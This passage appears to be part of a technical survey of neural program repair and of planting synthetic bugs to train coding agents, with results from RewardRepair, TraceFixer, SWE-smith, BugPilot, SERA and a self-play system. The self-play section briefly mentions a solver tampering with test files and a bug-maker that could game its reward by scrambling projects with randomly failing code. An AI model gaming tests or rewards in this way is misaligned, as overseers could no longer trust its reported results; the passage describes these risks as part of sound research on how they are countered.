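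They then trained a transformer to write the fixed line from the faulty one. After ten passes through the training data, it predicted about 83% of the tokens in unseen fixes correctly when given the correct preceding tokens, but it got only 4.5% of the complete fixes right. During the rest of training, token accuracy rose by only about two percentage points while the share of complete fixes it got right nearly tripled, so token accuracy alone was a poor measure of the model's progress.

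The loss can even be lower for the worse of two networks. Take a ten-token line with one wrong token. The first network gives a probability of 0.99 to each of the nine tokens it should copy, but only 0.05 to the correct replacement, with nearly all the rest on the old token. Its loss is about 3.09, and its most likely output is the faulty line. The second network gives 0.7 to each copied token and 0.6 to the replacement. Its loss is higher, at about 3.72, but the correct token is the most likely at every position, so it outputs the correct fix.

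Ding and colleagues had the network write only the change. Two pointers mark where the change begins and ends, and the decoder writes the new tokens. The first suggestion exactly matched the programmer's fix in 4.31% of test cases, against 3.30% for a network that wrote whole lines. With 25 suggestions per bug, the whole-line network did slightly better, at 8.20% against 7.83%. The edit network's suggestions for a bug usually all changed the same part of the line.

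Newer models copy well enough that writing out the whole program was among the most accurate formats in Cheng and colleagues' tests. Its main drawback now is the time and money spent reproducing unchanged text. In Liu's three collections, 74% to 98% of the tokens in the edited versions belonged to lines the model could have copied whole. A language model writes one token at a time but can read many at once, so Liu proposes that the model name a range of lines, which the system then feeds back to it in one step. For passages of 8 to 512 tokens, this was 7 to 303 times as fast as writing them out. Cheng and colleagues more simply trained the model to output whichever was shorter, the edit or the whole program. With edits that replace complete blocks or functions, this cut time and cost by over 30% on long programs, with about the same accuracy.

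### When a correct fix counts as an error

A bug can often be fixed correctly in several ways, but cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the reference fix. The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one, so any probability the model gives to another correct fix leaves less for the reference and raises the loss.

Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2022), in *Neural Program Repair with Execution-based Backpropagation*, give an example from a Java mathematics library:

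```java
-dim / 2      // faulty
-0.5 * dim    // the programmer's fix
-dim / 2d     // an equivalent fix, loss 0.4224
-d * dim      // does not compile, loss 0.1157
```

Java drops the remainder when it divides one whole number by another, so if `dim` is 3, the faulty expression gives −1 instead of −1.5. Writing `2d` makes Java keep the decimals, which repairs the bug. The last version uses a variable `d` that doesn't exist, but it gets a lower loss than the equivalent fix because it differs from the programmer's fix in one token instead of three.

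Their system, RewardRepair, uses a compiler and tests to adjust the loss. It first trains with ordinary cross-entropy on about 3.5 million pairs of faulty and fixed code. A second phase uses 123 real bugs from projects that compile and have tests. Each step of that phase works as follows:

1. The model writes a candidate fix, and the system calculates its cross-entropy loss L against the programmer's fix.
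2. The system checks that the candidate differs from the faulty code, compiles it, runs the developers' tests, and then runs extra tests generated from the correct program. It stops at the first failure.
3. The result determines a reward R, and the loss becomes (1 − R) × L.
4. The optimiser adjusts the network's weights to reduce this new loss.

| Result for the candidate | Reward R | Loss used in training |
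|---|---|---|
| Identical to the faulty code | −0.4 | 1.4 × L |
| Does not compile | −0.2 | 1.2 × L |
| Compiles but fails a developer's test | 0.2 | 0.8 × L |
| Passes the developers' tests but fails a generated one | 0.4 | 0.6 × L |
| Passes everything | 0.6 | 0.4 × L |

The reward only changes the size of each adjustment. If the model writes a correct fix in different words, training still pushes it towards the programmer's wording, at 40% of the usual strength. With these rewards, the loss would be about 0.139 for the version with the missing variable, which doesn't compile, and about 0.169 for the equivalent fix if it passed every test. The gap is much smaller than before, but the version that doesn't compile still has the lower loss.

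Among RewardRepair's 30 most likely candidates for each bug, an average of 45.3% compiled, against 39% for CURE, an earlier system. That doesn't show how much the reward helped, because the two systems also differ in other ways. Ye and colleagues tested the second phase separately, but they counted correct fixes, not candidates that compiled. When the model was given the fault's location, the second phase raised the number of correct fixes from 193 to 207 out of 901 bugs, or from 21.4% to 23.0%. The gain is small, but the second phase used only 123 additional bugs, and results improved on all four collections of test bugs.

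Many candidates still didn't compile. In one set of 1,883 failures, the most common error was a name the compiler could not find, with 606 cases. A model can't reliably avoid this error without access to the names the program defines.

### What the model reads besides the faulty line

In Ding and colleagues' data, 89.5% of the fixes used a token that was not in the faulty line, and 49.5% used one that appeared nowhere in the file. When they added up to 500 tokens of surrounding code to the input, the share of cases in which the whole-line network's first suggestion was right fell from 3.30% to 1.83%. The extra code should have helped, at least with the names it contained, and they could not identify the cause of the drop. RewardRepair's input is more selective, with ten lines around the fault and a summary of the class's variables and methods.

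Silva and colleagues found that their model did much better when its input included the location of the fault. The model then had to write only the replacement for the marked region. They compared three ways of showing that region. They also reported the network's results before repair training for the two ways that worked best at that stage.

| What the model reads | Correct fixes before repair training, of 488 | Correct fixes after repair training |
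|---|---|---|
| Function with the faulty region marked | Not reported | 139 |
| Function with the faulty region removed | 83 | 102 |
| Function with the region removed and the old code kept as a comment | 69 | 144 |

Seeing the faulty code made the untrained model worse, probably because ordinary programs rarely keep broken code in comments. After training, the model fixed 42 more bugs when it saw the faulty code. The best model that wasn't given the bug's location fixed 45 bugs, but the missing location can't explain the whole difference from models that had it, since the models without it also had to write longer or more awkward output.

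Compiler messages, test failures and stack traces also helped DrRepair, SelfAPR and DeepDebug. They describe what went wrong, but often leave out what the program should have computed. Bouzenia, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *TraceFixer*, added that information to the input of a model that repairs single lines of Python. One of their examples is a line from a real project that reserves too many network ports:

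```python
ports = [start_port + p for p in range(5)]
```

When `start_port` is 88, the line produces the list 88, 89, 90, 91, 92, but the programmer wanted it to stop at 91. TraceFixer reads the faulty line, the surrounding code, the desired state (here, the list from 88 to 91) and a run-time trace, which records up to three executed lines and the values of the variables they changed. It correctly changes `range(5)` to `range(4)`.

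Bouzenia and colleagues built the training data with a model that had learned to insert bugs by training on 47,314 real fixes in reverse. They used it to add bugs to thousands of working programs, ran both versions of each program, and recorded where their values first differed. They dropped programs that crashed or behaved differently from one run to the next. For comparison, they trained the same network without the traces and desired states.

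| Test bugs | First suggestion correct, code only | First suggestion correct, TraceFixer | Correct fix in first ten, code only | Correct fix in first ten, TraceFixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 planted bugs in contest programs | 50% | 63% | 78% | 87% |
| 300 planted bugs in textbook algorithms | 49% | 57% | 69% | 82% |
| 20 real bugs | 10% | 10% | 30% | 50% |

Bouzenia and colleagues report an improvement of 13 to 20 percentage points within the first ten suggestions, though their table gives a slightly wider range of 9 to 20. On the real bugs, the relative gain of 67% comes from fixing ten bugs instead of six. The first suggestion was correct for two bugs with or without the trace. A repair counts as correct only if it matches the known fix exactly, apart from spacing, so the scores may miss some correct repairs.

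TraceFixer's user has to supply the line to change, the point where the program's values first go wrong, and the correct values. For the planted bugs, the researchers got the correct values by running the original program without the bug, which someone with a real bug doesn't have. They suggest that a debugger could let programmers mark a wrong value and type in the correct one, but acknowledge that this may be hard in programs with large data structures.

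Even the right values don't always make the fix clear. One program sorted a list by the wrong property and needed `key=lambda x: len(x[1])` added to the call. The desired state shows the list in the correct order, but the model must still infer the rule that produces it. TraceFixer's first suggestion fixed 35% of the bugs involving function calls, compared with 60% to 80% for the other types, although each group contained only 20 bugs.

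### What pretraining on ordinary code changed

TraceFixer and RepairLLaMA both started from networks pretrained on large amounts of code. In *Generating Bug-Fixes Using Pretrained Transformers*, Drain, Svyatkovskiy and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of such pretraining on a Java system also called DeepDebug. They trained the same 400-million-parameter model on real bug fixes after different kinds of pretraining. For the Java pretraining, they hid 30% of the tokens in code from 67,000 projects and had the network restore them. A fix counted only if it matched the programmer's exactly.

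| Pretraining | Fixes found, of 12,380 | Fixes that did more than delete code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,049 (8.5%) | 400 |
| Java | 1,392 (11.2%) | 428 |
| English | 1,415 (11.4%) | 528 |
| English, then Java | 1,839 (14.9%) | 620 |

Pretraining on English and then Java raised the number of fixes by 75%. The gain was greatest for methods of 50 to 100 tokens, where fixes rose from 233 to 749. English probably helps because programmers choose meaningful names, such as `getMinElement`. The English pretraining used about 25 times as much computation as the Java pretraining, so it isn't clear that English is better to pretrain on.

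About two-thirds of the best network's fixes only deleted code. In methods under 50 tokens, pretraining added 241 fixes that only deleted code and 33 others. The deletions matched the programmers' own fixes, but they don't show that the network could write new code.

Larger networks also changed how researchers prepare the input. DeepFix replaced the identifiers in students' code with arbitrary names to keep its vocabulary small. Drain and colleagues found that placeholder names still helped small recurrent networks, which fixed 17.0% of short methods with placeholders and 9.2% with the original names. A transformer trained from scratch did better with the original names, fixing 14.6% with them and 11.1% with placeholders.

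By the time of RepairLLaMA, a pretrained model could fix many bugs without any repair training. CodeLlama, the model RepairLLaMA started from, correctly fixed 83 of the 488 *Defects4J* bugs when given their locations, and further training on real fixes raised that to 144. On a set of 162 simpler Java bugs, further training raised the total only from 103 to 109, and one version of the training reduced it to 99. Silva and colleagues suggest that training on code from a different kind of project made the model lose some of its earlier knowledge.

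In 2025 and 2026, repair systems usually start with a large pretrained model, which developers either prompt directly or train further. The benefit of further training depends on the model. In Cheng and colleagues' bug-fixing test, training on general code edits raised DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's score from 42.7% to 57.0% when it wrote out the whole program. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose only from 65.1% to 65.8%, and the 14B version fell from 71.5% to 70.4%. Developers of coding agents also use test results in training, now often through reinforcement learning, which rewards any solution that passes the tests, even if it differs from the reference fix.

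## Planting bugs in whole repositories to train coding agents

The repair models described so far take a faulty line, function or short program and write a fix. A coding agent works on a whole project, so its training examples have to be projects that run. Each example usually consists of a container (an isolated environment with the project and everything it depends on), a planted bug, at least one test that fails because of the bug, and often an issue (a written problem report like those users file on GitHub).

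A corrected file shows the final code but not the steps an agent should take to produce it. In the most common form of training, a stronger model, called the teacher, works on the planted bugs, and the developers record its reasoning, its commands and their output. Each record is called a trajectory. The developers usually discard trajectories that end with a failing test, then train a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the rest, using the same cross-entropy loss as before.

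Reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher. The agent attempts each bug several times, and training makes the actions in its successful attempts more likely. In a common version called GRPO, the adjustment for attempt i depends on how its reward R compares with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average R) / standard deviation of R

Suppose a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0. If two of eight attempts pass, A is about 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the agent learns nothing from that bug because the rewards don't differ.

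Most of the scores below are for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human reviewers judged solvable. Unless stated otherwise, the agent has one attempt at each task.

### Ways of breaking a working project

SWE-bench started with past code changes and then had to get the matching version of each project running. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) reversed the order, first setting up one working version of a project and then making hundreds of bugs in it. An existing agent installed 128 popular Python projects, none of them used in SWE-bench, and a person spent about eight minutes on each, checking the installation and setting up the code that reads the test results.

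They planted bugs in five ways:

- Rules made small edits, such as deleting a loop or changing an operator.
- A language model altered a function after being asked for a bug.
- A language model rewrote a function from its name, parameters and description alone. Nobody asked for a bug, so any mistake was accidental.
- A language model read a past change and undid it in the current version of the project, which avoided having to build old versions.
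- A script combined several of the bugs from the same file or part of the project.

A change counted as a usable bug only if it broke at least one previously passing test. In the table, the cost per usable bug is the cost per attempt divided by the share of attempts that produced a usable bug.

| Method | Attempts that broke a test | Model cost per attempt | Model cost per usable bug | Usable bugs |
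|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 40.2% | none | none | 15,641 |
| Asking for a bug | 56.0% | 0.38¢ | 0.7¢ | 17,887 |
| Rewriting a function | 35.0% | 3.93¢ | 11.2¢ | 4,173 |
| Undoing a past change | 33.8% | 5.53¢ | 16.4¢ | 2,344 |
| Combining bugs | 96.9% | none | none | 10,092 |

The collection cost $1,360, including installation and written issues for 10,000 of the bugs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the main teacher, made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of the bugs and solved 36%. Yang and colleagues kept at most three trajectories per bug, because repeated solutions to easy bugs made the student worse. Training on the remaining 5,016 trajectories raised the score of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, by 33.4 points to 40.2%.

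Many attempts to plant a bug fail because no test covers the altered code. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, first ran each project's tests to find which functions each test was linked to, then planted bugs only in those functions. Across 25 projects, the share of usable bugs rose from 35.0% (20,638 of 59,002) to 50.7% (24,995 of 49,318) with this method. The bug-making model was also given the relevant tests, so the choice of functions may not account for the whole gain.

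In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) also wanted accidental bugs, but larger ones. They told an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 to choose a new feature for a project and add it without breaking anything. If an existing test failed afterwards, they kept the result as a bug. For comparison, they had the same agent plant subtle bugs on purpose. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 41.4% of the accidental bugs, 54.6% of the deliberate ones and 65.9% of a sample from SWE-smith.

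Sonwane and colleagues argue that accidental bugs are more natural, and the mix of bug types was indeed closer to that of real bugs. However, the changes that introduced them were larger than those for real bugs, touching 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.2 for both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-smith. About half of those files were new, and about half of the added lines were documentation.

Some of the accidental bugs aren't really bugs. In one of the paper's examples, the agent added a module to Faker, a library that generates made-up data, and a test failed because it compared the available modules with a fixed list. The simplest way to pass that test is to remove a working feature. In another example, the failing test printed a message congratulating the programmer on improving the contrast of a colour scheme, with instructions to update the stored values.

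Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-at-Scale*, went back to reversing real fixes, as Tufano and colleagues had done for single methods. They used 13,407 reversed fixes from 688 projects to train Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to read a whole file and write a change that breaks it. In a second version, the trained model describes the bug in words and another model makes the edit, which follows instructions that don't mention a bug.

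Chen and colleagues gave each method up to five attempts at the same files from SWE-bench Verified. A bug counted as usable if it broke a test and a human judge considered it non-trivial. The first version produced a usable bug for 72.6% of the tasks and the second for 94.0%, while SWE-smith's rewriting method reached 72.2% at best. Three engineers also compared each synthetic bug with a real one and chose the one they would be more likely to encounter at work. They chose the synthetic bug in 55.9% of cases for the first version and 61.2% for the second. The higher figure means that the second version's bugs fit the engineers' idea of a typical bug better than real ones do, not that they are more realistic, since a perfect imitation would be chosen about 50% of the time.

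The first version used about 17,000 tokens per bug. Asking a general model for a bug took 4,000 to 10,000, rewriting took 35,000 to 63,000, and BugPilot's method took 2.29 million, because an agent has to build a whole feature each time. Chen and colleagues didn't train a repair agent on their bugs, so there is no benchmark gain to compare with the token use.

Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, did without planted bugs and tests altogether. They gave a teacher a working project, a randomly chosen function and a vague statement that the function had a certain type of problem, drawn from a list of 51. The teacher made some change, often a tidy-up, and wrote a description of it. It then started again with only the description and tried to reproduce the change. The check on the second attempt is the share of the first patch's changed lines that it contains:

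r = lines in both patches / lines in the first patch

If the first patch changes ten lines and the second reproduces six of them, r is 0.6. Shen and colleagues trained students on sets of up to 7,400 trajectories, selected with different minimum values of r. The students scored about the same whether the minimum was 1 or there was no minimum. Break-It-Fix-It, by contrast, did clearly worse without its checker. Shen and colleagues suggest that a trajectory with the wrong result can still show how to turn a request into an edit.

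With GLM-4.6 as the teacher, their method raised Qwen3-32B from 24.4% to 49.5%. They estimate that beating earlier agents with public code, data and models costs about $2,000, including training, and that matching Devstral-Small-2, a strong model, costs about $9,000. They also estimate that one SWE-smith trajectory costs about 52 cents, far more than planting the bug.

### A self-play system, step by step

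In December 2025, researchers from Meta and two universities released a system that needs neither a teacher nor written issues. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, one model both plants the bugs and fixes them, depending on its instructions. Break-It-Fix-It and BugLab had paired a bug-making model with a repair model, but on short pieces of code. The new system starts with only a container holding a project and its dependencies, and the model has to work out how to run the tests.

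1. **Inject a bug.** The model selects tests that pass and writes a script to run them and another to read the results. It then deletes substantial parts of the code, or undoes past changes found in the project's history, while keeping the project runnable.
2. **Weaken the tests.** The model deletes or loosens some of the tests that would reveal the bug. This imitates a real bug that escaped the test suite. The removed checks also serve as a precise statement of what the repaired program must do.
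3. **Validate the package.** The system confirms that the selected tests pass on the original code, that enough of them fail once the bug is in place, and that some of those failures disappear when the tests are weakened. It also restores each damaged file on its own. If this doesn't make at least one failing test pass, the system rejects the package.
4. **Let the solver try.** The model starts again as the solver, with the damaged code, the weakened tests and the list of removed checks. The system deletes the project's history so that the solver can't look up the original code. Before scoring an attempt, it puts the original test files back, so tampering with them doesn't help.
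5. **Reuse the failures.** A failed attempt leaves the project in a new faulty state, which combines the planted damage with the solver's own mistakes. The system presents this as a new bug. It does so only once per bug, because further rounds would be likely to repeat bugs it already has.

On a very small scale, suppose the planted bug changes `>` to `>=` in `count_above`. The model would hide it by deleting this line from the tests:

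```python
assert count_above([3, 5, 7], 5) == 1
```

The solver would receive the deleted line as a requirement and have to work out which part of the project violates it.

The validation in step 3 rejects some genuine bugs. If two damaged files each cause the same single test to fail, restoring either one alone leaves the test failing, so the system rejects the package.

The solver earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The reward for planting a bug depends on s, the share of attempts that fix it:

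- −1 if the package fails validation
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8s for anything in between

When the solver makes eight attempts, a bug it fixes once gets a reward of 0.775, one it fixes four times gets 0.1, and one it fixes seven times gets −0.575. This reward was meant to keep the bugs difficult but fixable for the solver, but a simpler reward for any valid package worked almost as well, perhaps because eight attempts give only a rough estimate of difficulty.

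The researchers applied the system to a 32-billion-parameter code model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Its score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 tasks. Both tests use written issues, which the model never saw during self-play. It also stayed ahead of a copy of the model trained by reinforcement learning on human-written or human-curated issues and tests. Planting bugs seems to be useful practice in itself, because training only on fixing bugs saved from earlier self-play gave a smaller gain. But the method takes a lot of computing power, and a standard run used 512 high-end graphics processors.

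Self-play can also stall. The researchers point out that a capable enough bug-maker could add code that fails at random and scramble the project so that the solver can't find it. The bug-maker could then produce any solve rate, and the solver would learn nothing. The bug-maker could also keep making one narrow kind of problem harder. The researchers recommend keeping it close to its original instructions and basing its work on a wide range of real projects.

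### Which bugs train better agents

Three of these projects compared kinds of bug while keeping the rest of the training the same or nearly the same. Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 507 trajectories from each of four methods. Sonwane and colleagues took a 32-billion-parameter model already trained on 5,621 trajectories and added about 1,200 more from one kind of bug.

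| Study | Bugs in the training data | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | Asking a model for a bug | 5.7% (±1.5) |
| SWE-smith | Rules | 8.6% (±1.8) |
| SWE-smith | Rewriting a function | 8.8% (±1.7) |
| SWE-smith | Undoing a past change | 9.2% (±1.7) |
| BugPilot | No additional bugs | 49.9% |
| BugPilot | Deliberate bugs planted by an agent | 49.9% |
| BugPilot | More SWE-smith bugs | 50.5% |
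| BugPilot | More reversed real commits | 50.7% |
| BugPilot | Accidental bugs from adding features | 51.9% |

Asking a model outright for a bug gave the worst result in both studies. It also did worst in self-play, where a model with no further guidance mostly made one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Training on bugs made by deleting code worked better, and mixing deletions with reversals of past changes worked best. None of these differences is large, and comparisons on SWE-bench Verified typically have an error of about two points, according to the self-play study. But asking outright did worst in three separate experiments, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

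The ranking of the other methods is much less certain. Simple rules did about as well as having a language model rewrite the code, without the cost of running a model. In BugPilot, training on accidental bugs scored 1.2 points higher than training on reversed commits, a difference of about six tasks. With a 14-billion-parameter student, adding accidental bugs in the same way lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%, although using them for reinforcement learning raised it to 42.2%.

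The evidence is mixed on whether real tasks train agents better than synthetic ones. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) found in a controlled comparison that SWE-smith's synthetic tasks gave slightly worse results than SWE-Gym, a much smaller set of real tasks, and concludes that real data is inherently more effective. In BugPilot's comparison, reversed commits and SWE-smith bugs gave almost equal results, and self-play beat human-curated tasks.

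The choice of teacher had a much larger effect than the choice of bug. Sonwane and colleagues also trained a student on solutions by GPT-5, which solved more of the bugs than Claude Sonnet 4. That student scored only 31.4%, compared with 49.9% for one trained similarly on Claude's solutions. GPT-5's trajectories contained very little explanation between commands, so they seldom showed the student the reasons for the teacher's actions.

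The content of the issue affects what the student learns to do. When Yang and colleagues replaced the written issue with the source code and output of a failing test, the student tried to reproduce the bug in only 127 of 500 test tasks, compared with 379 after training on written issues. The scores were close, at 7.3% and 7.7%, but the student trained on failing tests more often skipped reproducing the bug, a step that programmers rely on when no failing test exists.

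Training on the project that the agent will work on also helps, as SelfAPR found with much smaller models. With 700 extra trajectories from SymPy, a mathematics library, the SWE-smith agent's score on later SymPy tasks rose from 33.3% to 42.4%, though there were only 22 tasks. Shen and colleagues trained a student on 8,000 trajectories from Django, a web framework, for about $1,300. It scored 52.2% on 231 Django tasks, about the same as its teacher's 51.2%. Training on twice as many trajectories from other projects produced a lower score.

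### Planted bugs in machine-learning code

A bug in machine-learning code often doesn't fail any tests: the program runs to the end, but the model it trains makes worse predictions. *BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes the trained model's performance in its check for bugs. An agent damages a working project, and the damage counts as a bug if the program crashes or the model's performance drops by more than three standard deviations of the normal variation between runs. Where no measure of that variation was available, the drop had to be at least 10%.

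The agent often makes several edits at once, some of them harmless. The system sorts them for the benchmark by applying each one alone to the clean project and measuring the effect. This is a practical way to identify equivalent mutants, which are edits that don't change a program's behavior, but it requires many training runs. Wu and colleagues produced 6,674 broken versions of 222 projects and controlled the difficulty by varying the amount of damage.

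Qwen3.5-9B was trained on 200 of the projects and tested on the other 22. A repair counted as full only if it restored the performance and properly fixed every bug that mattered.

| Model | 1 bug | 5 bugs | 10 bugs | About 50 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.5% | 31.8% | 13.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90.9% | 27.3% | 31.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training | 72.7% | 22.7% | 18.2% | 0% |
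| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 13.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each project counts for 4.5 points, so the small model's lead over Opus 5.5 at ten bugs comes from a single project. With ten bugs, Opus 5.5 restored performance to 92.2% of the original on average, but it usually left some bugs in place.

The training also helped with ordinary software. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks, the small model improved from 24.3% to 33.0%. This gain required a mixture of easy and hard examples. Training on easy examples alone lowered the score to 17.0%, and training on hard ones alone gave 22.0%. Yang and colleagues had found no clear link between difficulty and training value, but they trained their student models only to imitate solutions, whereas Wu and colleagues added reinforcement learning.

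### How much of a score comes from the planted bugs

By late 2026, even inexpensive general-purpose models performed far better than most agents trained in these experiments. Chen and colleagues tested four of these models on SWE-bench Verified and on DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks that experts wrote from scratch and whose solutions never entered the projects' public histories.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE |
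|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 97.0% | 58.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.0% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91.8% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.6% | 24.3% |

These models are cheaper than their developers' flagships. In the studies above, the best agent trained on planted bugs was a 30-billion-parameter model from SWE-TRACE. It scored 63.5% on SWE-bench Verified, and 71.2% when a second model helped choose each step.

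Scores before and after training give a first idea of what the added data contributes.

| Student | Added training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | SWE-smith bugs solved mainly by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.8% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | SWE-smith bugs solved by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24.4% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | SWE-smith bugs and reversed commits solved by Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.0% | 49.9% |
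| Qwen3-32B | SERA's unverified changes by GLM-4.6 | 24.4% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Real tasks from *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* | 22.0% | 64.0% |

Similar SWE-smith data added 33 points to one model and about one point to a newer model of the same size, Qwen3. Part of the gap arises because Shen and colleagues limited how much text the agent could keep in context, but under the same limit the older model still scored 32.6% after training. They note that Qwen3 was already better at issuing commands in the required format. The older model probably gained so much because it still had to learn how to work as an agent.

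A model can get better at issuing valid commands while getting worse at repairing code. In BuggyMLE, training the model to imitate solutions raised the share of valid commands on SWE-bench Lite from 75.5% to 95.1% but lowered the share of tasks solved from 24.3% to 18.3%. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of tasks solved to 33.0%.

The large gains for Qwen3-32B can't be credited to planted bugs alone either, since it was copying a stronger model's work. SERA achieved nearly the same gain without confirming that there was a bug to fix. The 10.4 points gained from self-play, which used no teacher, are a better estimate of what planted bugs can add by themselves. However, earlier training had already prepared the self-play model for agent work.

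SWE-TRACE's score can be roughly broken down by method. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* reports a starting score of 22.0% for a model of the same type. Training SWE-TRACE's model to imitate Claude's and another strong model's solutions to planted bugs brought it to 59.2%. Reinforcement learning added 4.3 points, and help in choosing each step added another 7.7. The largest gain, about 37 points, reflects both the value of the bugs and the skill of the models that solved them. Chen and colleagues report only final results for the models that score above 90%, so those scores can't be broken down in the same way.

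## Testing on real bugs: the drop in accuracy and how to reduce it

Models trained on planted bugs usually do worse on real ones. DeepFix fully repaired 56% of programs with planted errors but only 27% of real student programs. BugLab's accuracy fell from about 70% on planted bugs to 26% on real ones. Break-It-Fix-It's first model often failed on errors that random damage seldom produces. The cause is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on.

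For bugs, the shift has two parts. Let π be the share of functions that contain a bug. The code a model meets is then a mixture:

P(code) = π × P(code | buggy) + (1 − π) × P(code | correct)

Planting bugs changes P(code | buggy), the distribution of buggy code, and usually also π, the fraction of programs that are buggy. Many training sets pair every damaged function with its correct version, so π is 0.5. In ordinary projects π is tiny. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) cites an estimate of one buggy program for every 2,000 correct ones.

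A model trained on the wrong kinds of bug misses real ones. If half of its training examples are buggy, it also raises too many false alarms on real code, most of which is correct. False alarms matter most when a tool scans code that nobody has complained about. When a test has already failed, the programmer knows there is a bug somewhere, so training on the wrong kinds of bug is the bigger problem.

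### The same four bug types, planted and real

Devlin, Uesato and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Code Repair using Neuro-Symbolic Transformation Networks*, measured the difference in kind by itself. They trained a repair model on Python functions with four types of planted bug:

- a wrong variable
- a wrong comparison operator
- `is` in place of `is not`, or the reverse
- a missing `self.` in front of a variable that belongs to an object

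The training set had 2.9 million functions from 19,000 GitHub projects, and the researchers planted new bugs at random for each pass through it. To find real bugs, they searched the same projects' histories for commits that changed exactly one line in a file and had a word such as "bug" or "fix" in the message. They kept the 926 that matched one of the four types. Every function in both tests contained exactly one bug, so the rarity of bugs in real code did not affect the results.

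The model had no access to tests or compiler messages. Simple rules generated every possible repair of the four types, and a network scored them and chose the highest-scoring one. For comparison, the researchers trained a plain sequence-to-sequence network to write the whole corrected function. An answer counted as correct only if it made the right change in the right place and changed nothing else.

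| Model | Planted bugs repaired | Real bugs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence network | 26% | 13% |
| Network that scores possible repairs | 86% | 41% |

The scoring network did far better because it didn't have to copy a function that was, on average, 98.5% identical to the input. But both networks lost about half their accuracy on real bugs, so the better design didn't reduce the relative drop.

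A different mix of bug types can't explain much of the drop, because accuracy fell for every type.

| Bug type | Planted bugs repaired | Real bugs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong variable | 82% | 36% |
| Wrong comparison operator | 80% | 29% |
| `is` and `is not` confused | 96% | 82% |
| Missing `self.` | 95% | 56% |

Even a test made up entirely of planted comparison bugs, the hardest planted type, would have given 80%.

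Part of the drop occurs because the real bugs were in longer functions, which had an average of 102 possible repairs, compared with 50 in the planted set. But the gap is still large between functions of similar size. Among those with 101 to 150 possible repairs, the model fixed 73% of the planted bugs and 36% of the real ones. The rest of the drop is probably because programmers catch the most obvious mistakes before committing, so the ones that reach a project's history are more often those that looked right.

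Real bugs are hard for people too. Devlin and colleagues gave four Python programmers 30 real bugs each, with every possible repair highlighted. The programmers chose the correct repair 37% of the time, compared with 60% for the model on the same functions, which were shorter than average. When the programmers had only four repairs to choose from, they got 76% right, so most of their difficulty came from searching through up to a hundred possibilities.

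### How rare bugs turn into false alarms

He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev separated the two parts of the shift by testing one detector, CuBERT, on three sets of functions. CuBERT is a transformer pretrained on source code. They trained it further to recognise functions with a wrong variable, using equal numbers of correct functions and functions with a planted bug.

The detector was close to perfect on a test set built the same way, with 336 planted bugs. When the researchers replaced these with 336 real bugs, recall (the share of bugs that the detector reported) fell by 56 percentage points, while precision (the share of its reports that were right) fell by only 7. They then added tens of thousands of correct functions from the same projects. Recall could not change because the bugs were the same, but precision dropped to 3%.

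That collapse follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a project has 20,000 functions, 10 of them buggy. A detector finds 90% of the bugs and raises a false alarm on 5% of the correct functions:

- true reports: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- false reports: 19,990 × 0.05 ≈ 1,000
- precision: 9 / 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

A programmer would have to read more than a hundred reports to find one bug. On a test set where half the functions are faulty, the same detector would have a precision of about 95%. In general, with recall r and false-alarm rate f,

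precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

When π is very small, precision depends mostly on the false-alarm rate f. For half the reports in the example to be right, f would have to fall from 5% to about 0.045%, or one false alarm per 2,200 correct functions.

The 5% in this example is realistic. The published precision and recall of a CuBERT detector trained only on planted bugs imply that it raised false alarms on about 5.4% of correct functions.

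### Training in two phases

He and colleagues reduced both parts of the shift by training in two phases. The first phase used about 150,000 correct functions and the same number with planted bugs, enough for the network to learn what a wrong variable or operator looks like. The second phase used a small number of real bugs among a realistic amount of correct code, which for wrong variables was 626 real bugs and 118,888 correct functions. The researchers kept each project entirely in the training, validation or test set.

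With so much correct code, a network can reduce its loss by becoming slightly more confident about functions it already classifies correctly. To counter this, the researchers replaced cross-entropy with focal loss for the decision on whether a function is buggy:

loss = −(1 − p)² × ln p

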